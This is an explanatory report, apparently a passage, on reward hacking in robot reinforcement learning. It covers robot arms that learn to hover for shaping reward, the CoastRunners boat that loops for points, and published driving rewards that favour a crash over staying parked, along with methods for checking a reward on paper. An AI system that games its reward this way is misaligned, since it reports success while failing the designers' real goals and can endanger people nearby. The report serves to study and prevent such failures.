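# Reward hacking in robot learning and how reward-only evaluation hides unacceptable behaviour

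## How robots learn from reward, and what reward hacking is

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a machine a high reward but fails to do, or violates, what its designers wanted. It arises in reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a machine learns by trial and error. The machine acts, a program converts the result into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. Engineers use these methods to teach robots to walk, grasp, push and assemble. Designers can't write "do the job properly" as a formula, so they choose something a computer can calculate, such as the distance between a gripper and an object, and training improves that quantity. If the people deciding whether to accept the robot look only at the same number, they may accept a machine that has learned the wrong thing.

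### One arm, one block, one bin

When a robot arm has to put a block in a bin, its control program collects an observation many times a second. MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube*, the documentation for a simulated task with a common research arm, lists joint angles and velocities, the cube's pose, the target position and the previous action as parts of the observation. The action is a short list of numbers (eight in that task) that command the arm and gripper. An observation usually describes only part of the world. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field, reserves the word "state" for a complete description.

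The policy is the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into actions. In practice it is a neural network, and learning means adjusting its parameters. During training, the network typically outputs an average action and the program adds random noise to it, so the arm does slightly different things from the same starting position. Training relies on this variation to find better ways of grasping the block, and it can find flaws in the reward the same way.

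One recorded run of the policy, in simulation or on a robot, is a rollout. Each step of the rollout produces a reward, and the return adds them up, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the second, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid with γ = 0.99 and fifty actions a second, so a reward one second away counts for about 60 percent of its full weight, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1 percent. The reward for finishing a slow task may therefore have almost no weight when the decisive action happens, which is part of what makes credit assignment (working out which earlier actions earned a later reward) hard. The undiscounted sum is also common, and OpenAI notes that practitioners blur the two,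 so a reported return needs a label saying which one it is.

Learning also relies on two other quantities, value and advantage. The value of a situation is the return the policy can expect from there on. The advantage of an action is how much better it does than the policy's average choice in the same situation. Suppose the policy's expected return is 40 when the gripper is just above the block, and closing the fingers raises it to 46. Closing the fingers then has an advantage of 6, even if it earns no immediate reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) puts confusing reward with value first in a list of practical pitfalls.

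To update the policy, the algorithm gathers a batch of rollouts, estimates the advantage of each action taken, and shifts the parameters to make actions with positive advantage more probable and those with negative advantage less probable. It then discards the batch and gathers a new one with the updated policy. The most common algorithm in the robot work described here, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how far a single update can move the policy.

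This takes far more practice than a physical arm could give. Isaac Lab - Arena's *Franka Lift Object Task* trains an arm to lift objects from scratch in 512 simulated copies at once, for 12,000 iterations, in about six hours on one graphics processor. Bora ran 2,048 copies for 24 steps between updates and made roughly 13,500 updates, a total of some 660 million steps, or about five months of uninterrupted robot time. Simulation runs much faster with more hardware. *Isaac Lab* (2025), NVIDIA's report on its simulation framework, gives a rate of over 1.6 million steps a second for an arm opening a cabinet drawer, with 16,384 copies on eight processors. In each step, the framework applies the action, advances the physics, checks whether the rollout has ended, computes the reward, resets any finished copies and produces the next observation.

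A flaw that a human tester would meet once in a thousand tries will turn up many times in 660 million noisy steps of practice. Each time it raises the return, the update makes it a little more likely to turn up again.

Engineers then transfer the policy to hardware. A simulator never matches the real arm exactly, so during training they vary friction, masses, lighting and textures between simulated copies, hoping the policy will cope with the real values. This is called domain randomisation. The reward calculation is often not transferred with the policy. *Ada-BFM* (2026), a system for humanoids that handle objects, computes its reward from simulated object states and contact measurements that the deployed policy does not need as inputs. A robot running such a policy is no longer scored as it works, but its network retains any behaviour it learned from a badly written reward.

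Some teams do train on physical robots, although this is harder. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, attributes the difficulty to slow interaction, costly resets, equipment wear, delayed rewards and safety risks.

### What goes into the reward

A typical robot reward is a weighted sum:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Each rᵢ measures one thing, and its weight wᵢ sets how much that counts. In MotrixLab's cube task, the first term is 1.5 × (1 − tanh(d/0.1)), where d is the distance in metres from hand to cube. It is worth about 0.36 at ten centimetres and rises to 1.5 at contact. A lifting term has weight 30, and two terms for bringing the cube to its target have weights 10 and 20. The lifting term is meant to encourage the arm to grasp and lift the cube, but its condition tests only whether the cube is more than four centimetres up and the hand is within five centimetres of it. The condition uses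 height and nearness as a proxy for grasping, where a proxy is a computable quantity used in place of what the designer wants.

Walking and running robots need reward functions with more terms. *Push the Limit* (2026), on sprinting with a full-size humanoid, gives weight 5.0 to matching the commanded velocity and penalises exceeding joint position limits (−5.0), joint velocity limits (−5.0) and torque limits (−0.01), as well as joint acceleration (−2.5 × 10⁻⁷). The acceleration penalty can matter despite its small weight, because accelerations can be very large numbers. It matters more for safety that any of these penalties can be outweighed. A policy that strains a joint still gets a higher total reward if the straining earns more from other terms than the penalty subtracts.

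This report distinguishes three kinds of reward. The raw task reward is the reward for the task itself, before any shaping, weighting, clipping or normalising. A shaping term is an extra reward that guides learning towards the task, such as a reward for being near the block in the block-and-bin example. The training reward is the single number the learner receives at each step after all the processing. Designers add shaping because the raw task reward is often sparse, meaning it arrives only on rare events such as completion. Booth, Knox and colleagues report that a true task metric of 1 for success and 0 otherwise is hard to learn from, so experts usually replace it with a denser reward that they find by trial and error.

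robosuite, a toolkit for simulating robot arms, has a pick-and-place task in which all three are visible. The raw task reward is 1.0 for each object in its correct bin. Until then, shaping pays up to 0.1 for reaching towards an object, 0.35 for grasping it, between 0.35 and 0.5 for lifting it and between 0.5 and 0.7 for holding it near the bin. (robosuite pays the largest of these and does not add them up, so the weighted sum is the usual form but not the only one.) Finally the program rescales the result. With four objects in play and the default scale, one correctly placed object contributes 0.25 to the training reward, though its raw task reward is 1.0.

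On those figures, with a single object and the default rollout of 1,000 steps, an arm that never finishes the task can earn nearly the same undiscounted return as one that does. An arm that gets the object to the bin after 100 steps and then holds it just above the bin for the remaining 900 collects close to 630 while hovering. An arm that fumbles for 370 steps and then puts the object in the bin collects 630 for the finished task, plus a little for the fumbling.

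A direct test of the outcome distinguishes an arm that completes the task from one that only hovers, however long it hovers. In the source code for *place_sphere*, a task in the ManiSkill simulation toolkit, success requires that the object is on the bin and almost motionless, and that the gripper has let go. The code computes this yes-or-no result separately from the dense reward.

### High reward, wrong behaviour

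Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the reward but fails to do what the designer wanted or violates it. Bora uses a broader term, proxy divergence, for any case in which the proxy indicates success while the physical target is absent, and applies it to the tests and thresholds around training as well as to the reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* defines reward hacking formally as a property of pairs of reward functions.

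Reward hacking is different from simply failing at the task. If the arm waves about in the air and never touches the block, it earns a low reward, which correctly reflects its bad behaviour. More training, a better algorithm or an easier version of the task may fix this. If the arm is hacking its reward, more of the same training will probably make it better at behaviour the designer didn't want.

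A fault in the measuring equipment is also not reward hacking in itself. A camera mounted a few centimetres out of line gives wrong distances for every policy, good or bad. Bora gives an example from an evaluation of how well a simulated humanoid kept its balance. After a push of 0.5 metres per second from one side, 88 percent of robots fell, but only 50 percent fell after a push of 2.0 metres per second from the same side. The test had reset all the robots at the same moment, so the push caught every robot at the same point in its stride. No policy had learned to exploit the test. The measurement was wrong, and adding more robots would have made the figure more precise without correcting the error.

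Measurement faults and reward hacking are harder to separate when a policy learns to exploit a fault. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) constructs such a case. A simulated arm has to reach a target, but it can corrupt its reward signal by staying in one region of its workspace. Random movement is very unlikely to produce this behaviour, but TD3, a standard learning algorithm, consistently found it once a target happened to fall inside the region. It seems reasonable to call the corrupted signal a measurement fault and the learned habit of seeking it out reward hacking. The distinction matters in practice because repairing the sensor will not by itself retrain the policy.

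Reward hacking requires no cunning, despite its name. The learning update raises the probability of actions that had a positive advantage, and the designer's intention affects it only through the reward. An arm that hovers over the bin learned to do so because hovering earned reward, not because it understood the task and decided to cheat.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known example of reward hacking, which comes from the computer game CoastRunners. Players race boats around a course, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just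 as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without finishing the course.

DeepMind (2020) interprets the targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was optimal. One could also argue from OpenAI's description that the raw task reward was missing, because nothing in the score directly represented the race. Either way, a benchmark that recorded only the score would have ranked this agent above human players.

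### What changes with a physical robot

The boat's fires and crashes did no harm, because the next race began with a new boat. A physical arm exerts force on real things, and a single bad rollout can crack the block, bend the gripper or injure someone nearby. Other damage builds up slowly. A policy that makes the arm tremble on its way to the bin may place every block correctly and still wear out the joints over months, and the return of any one rollout will hardly show it.

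A large part of simulation's appeal is that it protects the hardware during training. *Isaac Lab* describes high-speed collisions and hardware malfunctions as difficult to reproduce in the real world and dangerous to equipment and people. But a simulated collision carries no penalty unless someone writes one into the reward, so a policy can complete hundreds of millions of steps without ever experiencing the consequence its designers would care about most.

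The larger difference is that a robot's task has more requirements that nobody writes down. The boat's designers left out one thing, the race. A person who hears "put the block in the bin" also knows not to crush the block, sweep the cup off the table, throw from across the room, or lean on the bin until it tips. For the robot, each of these needs a term in the reward, a hard limit in the controller or a test after training. *Push the Limit* has separate entries for position, velocity, torque and acceleration, and these cover only what the robot might do to its own joints.

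Anyone who trains such a policy, or decides whether to accept one, therefore needs to start by writing down what must physically happen and which forces, speeds and contacts are out of bounds whatever the return. They also need to check on paper that acceptable behaviour earns more reward than the alternatives. The next step is to choose between relying on a sparse task reward and adding shaping, and to look for ways the policy might exploit each term. If a trained network will score the robot from images, it needs to be tested before any policy learns from it. During training, the engineer records every reward component alongside the measured outcomes, and afterwards judges the policy by what it did. If the reward and the outcomes disagree, the reward needs to be repaired and put through the same checks.

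## Stating acceptable behaviour and checking the reward on paper

Work on the block-and-bin arm should start with a written specification, finished before anyone writes reward code. The specification contains outcome predicates and behaviour limits. Outcome predicates are yes-or-no tests of what must physically happen, which a program computes without using the reward. Behaviour limits are bounds on force, speed, joint position and contact. Once reward code exists, it is tempting to describe the task in terms of what the code already computes, such as height and nearness instead of a grasp.

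### A specification for the block and the bin

The outcomes below must all hold at the end of a rollout, and the limits must hold at every step.

| Part | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The block is in the bin | Its centre is inside the walls and below the rim |
| Outcome | The arm has let go | Gripper and block are not in contact |
| Outcome | The block has settled | It moves slower than 1 cm/s for a full second |
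| Outcome | The surroundings are intact | The bin is upright and within 2 cm of its starting place; the cup has moved less than 1 cm |
| Outcome | The job is done in time | All of the above hold within 20 seconds |
| Limit | No crushing | Grip force stays below 20 N |
| Limit | No throwing | The gripper releases the block only over the bin, less than 10 cm above its floor |
| Limit | No hard knocks | Force between the arm and anything but the block stays below 10 N |
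| Limit | No strain on the arm | Joints stay 5° inside their stops and below 80 percent of rated torque |

The numbers are illustrative, and a real team would take them from the strength of the block, the arm's data sheet and the safety rules for the room. The success test in ManiSkill's *place_sphere* covers roughly the first three rows, and a block thrown from across the room would pass all three if it came to rest in the bin.

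Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) give the same warning in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, using the example of a humanoid that has to push a package. If the reward depends mainly on the package reaching its goal, the robot may throw it. In their system, a vision-language model (a network that takes in images as well as text) splits the instruction into subtasks before it writes reward code. In their illustration, the first list includes "contact the package" and "push the package to the target". After reviewing recordings of trained policies, the model revises these to keeping contact with both hands and pushing gently. A team writing its own specification should expect the first draft to be too loose in a similar way.

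Textbooks tell designers to reward what they want achieved, not how they think the machine should achieve it. A rule about how the robot acts still belongs in the specification if people would object to the behaviour it forbids even when the block ends up safely in the bin. The rule against throwing looks like a "how", but it meets this test because the next thrown block might hit somebody. Nobody would object to an arm that approached the block from the left instead of from above, so "approach from above" is at most a hint for the learner.

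The specification also has to be kept separate from all optimisation, whether by the learning algorithm, an engineer who adjusts weights until the success rate rises, or a script that keeps the best of fifty saved policies. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems that automate the engineer's part. A language model writes candidate rewards, a learner trains on each, and the program keeps and revises the best. The language model isn't shown any reward that came with the environment. But some of these systems rank the candidates by benchmark score. Because the search has then selected for that score, it is no longer an independent test of the winner.

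The tests should run in a separate program that the reward code never calls and that reads the simulator's physical state or its own sensors. The team can develop on some start positions and object layouts and hold others back for acceptance. The reward should usually penalise breaking the limits too, but the acceptance test needs its own measurement. If the penalty and the test both rely on a contact sensor that misses glancing blows, a policy can learn to strike glancing blows and still pass.

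### Ranking a few trajectories by hand

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021) proposes eight sanity checks for reward functions, most of which need no training. The simplest is to write down two real or hypothetical trajectories (sequences of states and actions), where people agree that one is better, and compute the return of each. If the worse trajectory has the higher return, the reward function is wrong.

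Suppose the block-and-bin reward adds 10 when the block comes to rest in the bin, subtracts 0.01 for every step, and subtracts 2 if the cup falls over.

| What the arm does | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the block to the bin and lets go | 300 | 10 − 3.0 = 7.0 |
| Rushes, and sweeps the cup off the table | 90 | 10 − 0.9 − 2 = 7.1 |
| Throws the block into the bin | 60 | 10 − 0.6 = 9.4 |
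| Does nothing until time runs out | 1,000 | −10.0 |

Only the first row meets the specification, and it ranks third. A larger penalty for the cup would fix the second row but would do nothing about the throw, because no term in the reward measures throwing. Knox and colleagues list missing attributes as a separate check. A quick way to do this check is to identify, for each line of the specification, which reward term would change if the arm violated it.

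These sums leave out discounting, as do those of Knox and colleagues, who note that this is generally considered correct for defining a task that ends, although nearly all the papers they reviewed discounted to help the learner. The sums are worth repeating with the learner's discount factor. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 that arrives after 300 steps is worth less than half a point at the start, so the careful placement falls to about −0.5. The throw falls to about 5, and doing nothing comes to −1, so careful work is now barely better than doing nothing.

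A pass or fail on each pair doesn't show how bad a reward is overall. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the check into a graded score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, and the score compares that ranking with the one the reward produces. When there are no ties, it is

(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1. Say a supervisor ranks the careful placement first, then doing nothing, then throwing, then sweeping the cup away. Of the six pairs, the reward agrees on two (careful placement above doing nothing, throwing above sweeping) and disagrees on four, so it scores −0.33.

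In a study, eleven practitioners picked rewards that produced good policies 41 percent more often when they had access to this score than when they saw only the reward functions. That is encouraging, but the study was small and used one simple grid task. The score also describes only the trajectories that somebody thought to rank.

Programs can run the same check automatically. CARD, one of the systems that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* covers, stores trajectories from earlier rounds. Before training a policy on a new candidate reward, it tests whether that reward ranks the successes above the failures. Where a simulator is available, testing a reward with short hand-written control programs takes nearly as little effort as arithmetic. The same paper tried two such programs on the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. One hopped while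 facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned at least 75 percent of the reference reward. Writing and running such programs could have exposed this flaw in an afternoon, before any training run.

### Working out what the weights trade

The weights in a reward also set trade-offs that people might never knowingly accept. Suppose a vehicle receives +1 per metre of progress and −20 per collision. Twenty metres of progress cancel one collision, so a manoeuvre that hits something but gains 21 metres scores higher than staying put. Over a kilometre, a vehicle that collides 49 times finishes with 20 points, while one that stays parked finishes with zero. If a collision ends the rollout, the vehicle also loses any reward it would have received afterwards, so the calculation has to include the rule for ending a rollout.

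In most real decisions, a collision is possible but not certain. Knox and colleagues handle this with an indifference point, the probability of success, p, at which attempting the task and declining it have the same expected return.

G(decline) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(failure)

Suppose the arm's designers raise the cup penalty from 2 to 50. A careful placement still earns 7, an equally slow one that knocks the cup over earns −43, and doing nothing earns −10. Attempting the task and doing nothing then have equal expected reward when p, the probability of a careful placement, is 0.66. Making the attempt therefore has the higher expected reward even if the arm knocks the cup over in a third of its attempts, because doing nothing is penalised so heavily. The penalty would have to be 17,000 to move the break-even point to one cup in a thousand attempts.

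With a penalty that large, an unskilled learner may lose points on every attempt and so learn never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this objection and answer that designers can start from a reasonably good policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. For requirements this strict, it also seems sensible to put a hard limit in the controller instead of relying on a penalty weight alone.

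They applied both checks to published work on autonomous driving. Of 19 papers from robotics, machine-learning and driving venues, they examined ten in detail, and they had to write to the authors of nine because the papers did not fully specify the problem. Nine of the ten rewards allowed a comparison between a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Under seven of the nine, the crash earned more. (One of the seven came from a racing game, which they say should not be judged by real-world safety standards.)

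The relative sizes of the reward terms explain how this happens. One of the seven reward functions added the car's speed in km/h every tenth of a second and subtracted 100 points for hitting another vehicle. At 60 km/h, the car makes up that penalty in less than two-tenths of a second. Under Knox and colleagues' assumptions, the drive that ended in a crash scored 16,900, compared with 0 for the parked car.

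The two rewards that ranked parking above crashing still tolerated too much risk. One was for a car crossing an intersection, where a crash returned −10.1, waiting returned −1 and success returned 0.8, so the break-even probability of success, p, is about 0.835. Over a route of about 20 metres, that equals one collision every 0.11 km. The other reward was the strictest of the nine and broke even at one collision every 1.02 km, about 2,000 times the rate that Knox and colleagues roughly estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Their comparison implies that those drivers travel about 2,000 km per collision. To be that strict, the simple reward of +1 per metre would need a collision penalty of about two million instead of 20.

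The paper's appendix incorrectly lists the crash return used to calculate the 1.02 km result as −515.71. The reward formula gives about −2,342, and only that value reproduces the result.

All nine rewards score a completed drive above a crash, so a flawless driver trained on any of them would still be safe. The ranking of crashing and parking matters when a driver can't reliably avoid collisions, as is true of every policy early in training and many at the end. The returns depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but the gaps are so wide that other reasonable assumptions probably wouldn't change the overall result.

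Even a reward term that looks reasonable can imply a strange trade-off. Knox and colleagues consider rewarding the fraction of the route completed. A service that always drops its passengers halfway would then get the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. Similarly, if the arm were rewarded for progress towards the bin, carrying every block halfway would get the same reward as delivering half of them.

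### How often experts get it wrong

This arithmetic is simple, but few designers seem to do it. Eight of the teams behind the driving papers described their design process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy looked satisfactory. Booth and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward that way.

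The researchers then watched 30 people design rewards. The participants, who all had some background in reinforcement learning, were seventeen doctoral students, seven advanced undergraduates, five research master's students and one postdoctoral researcher from four American research universities. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings for a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, which has food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

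Fifty-three percent of the participants submitted a reward that encoded the wrong task. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well on the real objective as the best policy for the true reward. With the food and water in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the rewards were valid, but only 47 percent remained valid when the two were as far apart as possible.

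The most common cause was that people scored how good each state seemed without thinking about how the scores would add up. One participant gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1.0 for being both. Each number looks reasonable by itself, but the best policy under this reward is to drink for ever. An agent that stays at the water and drinks earns up to 0.3 a step. If the food is nine steps away, a round trip earns about 2.7 on the way out and about 10 from eating before thirst returns, then loses about 9 on the way back. That averages 0.13 a step, without accounting for the roughly 60 percent chance of becoming thirsty before reaching the food. Comparing two trajectories on paper would have exposed the error.

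The study also found overfitting, in which a reward works well with one learning algorithm and badly with others. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layout. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68 percent), a discarded reward beat the final choice by a wide margin under at least one algorithm. In a separate experiment, one reward gave an average cumulative score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. Changing only the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 also produced a ranking of 5,196 rewards that barely correlated with the original (rank correlation 0.07).

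These percentages come from one toy problem, a one-hour session and mostly student participants, so they shouldn't be read as error rates for professional robotics teams. The task was also far simpler than anything a robot arm does, and its true objective was known exactly. A reward with fifteen terms is unlikely to be easier to get right than one with four numbers. The overfitting result also shows that checking a reward on paper tests whether it describes the task, but not whether a particular algorithm can learn from it.

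### Why no proxy is safe for every policy

One might hope to find a proxy that is imperfect but harmless, so that improving it never makes the real outcome worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a paper also listed as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, made this idea precise. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

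J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

The proxy and true rewards are hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If no pair of policies in the set allows this, the two rewards are unhackable.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1, and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0. The owner would prefer the two clean rooms, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen, it is unhackable, because a plan that scores higher than another on the proxy is never worth less to the owner.

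A proxy reward that ignores differences in value between rooms can be safe or hackable, depending on how large the differences are. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 for every room. If the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, any two rooms are worth more than any one, so the proxy is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy is hackable because it ranks the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

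The proxies in this example are safe only because the robot has just eight possible plans. Suppose it can also act at random, and its proxy reward ignores the kitchen. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40 percent of the time scores 0.4 on the proxy and is worth 1.4 to the owner. One that never cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5. Switching from the first behaviour to the second therefore raises the proxy return while lowering the true return.

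Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. Their theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current step, and a policy set that contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with all small variations on it. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or if both rank all the policies identically. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem allows both.)

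The reason is that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Unless the true and proxy rewards rank policies the same way, or one of them rates all policies equally, some small change in behaviour will raise one return and lower the other, and that change is available whenever every small change is. Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't prevent this, because both sets still contain open sets. However, for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists.

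This result is weaker in practice than it may sound. It shows that a bad pair of policies exists somewhere in a very broad set, but not that a particular learner, from a particular starting point, will ever move from the good policy to the bad one. It also counts a minute loss of true return the same as a catastrophe. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. (A later definition, based on the correlation between proxy and true reward, is less strict and is relevant to repairing a reward.) The theorem does suggest that it is not worth looking for a proxy that is safe under unlimited optimisation. The practical aim is to remove the ways the learner is likely to find of raising the proxy return while lowering the true return.

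### Rejecting a reward without certifying it

One pair of trajectories that the reward ranks in the wrong order is enough to reject it, and finding that pair may take ten minutes. Approving a reward on paper would mean checking every trajectory the learner might produce in every layout it might meet, and people always think of far fewer. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a reward is best treated as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. Maximising the same reward in a new situation, such as unfamiliar terrain, may produce behaviour that nobody wanted.

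Choosing only difficult test cases doesn't solve this. In simulated driving experiments, He and Dragan's *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searched for the environments most useful for correcting a flawed reward, and some were easy by a standard measure. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. A designer who picked test cases by how crowded the road looked would have skipped it.

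The checks are also laborious. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of autonomous driving, found no comprehensive method for validating rewards apart from the manual checks of Knox and colleagues. According to the survey, driving is so complex that checking by hand whether a reward unintentionally encourages bad behaviour is impractical. That seems right when the question is open-ended, but comparing a few named trajectories takes little work, and a single comparison revealed a problem in seven of nine published driving rewards. A team can keep its list of trajectories beside the specification, add each exploit found in training, and recompute the returns whenever anyone changes a weight.

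## Sparse task rewards, shaping, and how credit for the task is lost

The simplest reward for the block-and-bin arm is 1 when the block is in the bin and every line of the specification holds, and 0 otherwise. It is easy to defend because no trajectory that fails the task gets a reward. But early in training the arm may never succeed, which would leave the learner with no reward to learn from.

### When the reward almost never arrives

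Suppose an untrained arm, moving roughly at random, completes the task in one of every 10,000 rollouts, and the learner collects 1,000 rollouts before each update. The chance that a batch contains no success is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. In such a batch every return is zero, so a rollout that came within a centimetre of success scores the same as one that knocked the cup over. No action is rated better or worse than average, and the update carries no information about the task.

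About one batch in ten contains a successful rollout, and usually only one. The update then makes every action in that rollout slightly more likely, including the fumbles, and the next few batches will probably contain no successes.

*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the same problem. A success signal at the end of a task doesn't show whether an action advanced the task, changed nothing or undid earlier progress. Longer tasks make this worse, because successes become rarer and the robot makes more decisions before it gets any feedback.

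Sparse rewards can work well when the policy starts out with some skill. A policy that already succeeds one time in five earns a reward in about 200 of every 1,000 rollouts. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), which trains robots with a learned estimate of task progress, compared its dense reward with a sparse one on ten simulated tasks, starting from pretrained robot models. The sparse reward reached 79.9 percent success and the dense one 81.0 percent. The dense reward mainly sped up training, taking 395 rollouts instead of 560 to reach 80 percent of its final success rate. On eight real-world tasks the gap was much wider, with 68.0 percent success for the sparse reward and 95.2 percent for the dense one, but the two sides also used different learning algorithms, so the gap can't be attributed to the reward alone.

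Some tasks are also easy enough to complete by chance. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to rotate a crystal into a target orientation, with a reward of −1 for every step and +100 for reaching the target. Training was slower than with a dense reward that scored each movement, but the final agent performed equally well.

Another option is to turn failed attempts into successful examples. *RoboBallet* (2025), which plans movements for several arms that must reach many points, uses hindsight experience replay. After a failed rollout, the program makes an imaginary copy in which some of the target points lie where the arms went. The arms succeed in the copy, so the learner gets a mixture of successes and failures. This worked about as well as a carefully tuned shaped reward. The method suits reaching tasks because a target point can be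 anywhere. It is harder to use for putting a block in a bin, because a real bin where the block landed would have changed the collisions on the way.

### How payment for nearness makes hovering profitable

Shaping addresses sparse rewards more directly. If the arm gets a reward for bringing the block near the bin, nearly every rollout contains some information, and the learner can improve from the first batch. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reports Laud and DeJong's measure of this benefit, the "reward horizon", which is the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. Shaping shortens it from hundreds of steps to one or two.

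The trouble starts if the payment continues for as long as the arm stays near. Suppose nearness earns 0.9 per step, the discount factor is 0.99, and a rollout lasts at most 200 steps. To keep the sums short, suppose also that the arm is near from the start. An arm that hovers until time runs out gets

0.9 × (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 78.

An arm that finishes at step 60 for a bonus of 10, which ends the rollout, scores about 46 in total, with about 41 from nearness and 5.5 from the discounted bonus. That is 32 points less than it would score by hovering, because it gives up 140 steps of nearness reward. The bonus has to exceed about 67 before finishing at step 60 scores higher than hovering.

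Even then, the reward doesn't favour finishing early. With a bonus of 70, finishing at step 60 returns about 79, but hovering for 199 steps and then finishing on the last step returns about 87. An early finish beats a late one only if the bonus exceeds about 89, which is the value of hovering for ever at this discount factor (0.9/0.01 = 90), less one step's discount. Without discounting, the nearness rewards add up to more, and the bonus for finishing at step 60 must exceed 126.

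The robosuite reward function similarly gave reward for hovering over the bin, but it also kept giving reward after the task was finished. If the rollout ends on success, a policy that finishes the task loses the reward it could have collected in the remaining steps.

One solution is to shrink the reward for nearness. *DenseReward* (2026) keeps the simulator's sparse success reward and uses the maximum rollout length to scale the accumulated dense reward down to a comparable size. In the example, dividing 0.9 by 200 gives 0.0045 per step. Hovering for the whole rollout then yields about 0.4, while finishing at step 60 for a bonus of 1 yields about 0.75. The paper reports only that results were "competitive or improved" compared with the sparse reward alone. A smaller nearness reward makes hovering less attractive, but it also gives the learner a weaker signal.

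### How the policy stops learning about the task

With the bonus of 10, the learning algorithm does not initially bias the policy towards hovering, and an early success may even strengthen the right behaviour. The policy loses that behaviour over several stages.

Early in training, the arm flails and is only occasionally near the bin, so its expected return is perhaps 20. A lucky finish at step 60 returns 46, which is 26 more than expected, while a rollout that stays near the bin throughout returns 78, which is 58 more than expected. The update makes both kinds of behaviour more likely, but it has a stronger effect on staying near the bin. Rollouts that stay near the bin for at least part of the time are also far more common than finishes.

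As the arm spends more time near the bin, its average return rises. Once the average passes 46, the same lucky finish is worse than average, and the update starts to discourage the actions that led to it, even though the reward and the bonus haven't changed.

Eventually the value estimate reflects the full return from hovering, which is about 68 for an arm with 141 steps left (assuming the network can tell how much time remains). Completing the task at that moment yields 0.9 plus the bonus of 10, so its advantage is about −57. Smaller departures from hovering also reduce the reward. If the arm must back off to clear the rim of the bin and the nearness reward falls to 0.5 for one step, the arm loses 0.4 on that step and gains nothing unless a success follows.

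The policy therefore makes departures less likely, and training usually also reduces the random variation in its actions. The data then no longer contains successes, which are the examples that connect actions with the task reward. The average return may look excellent throughout. An engineer who then raises the bonus to 100 may see no change, because a bonus the arm never collects doesn't appear in any return.

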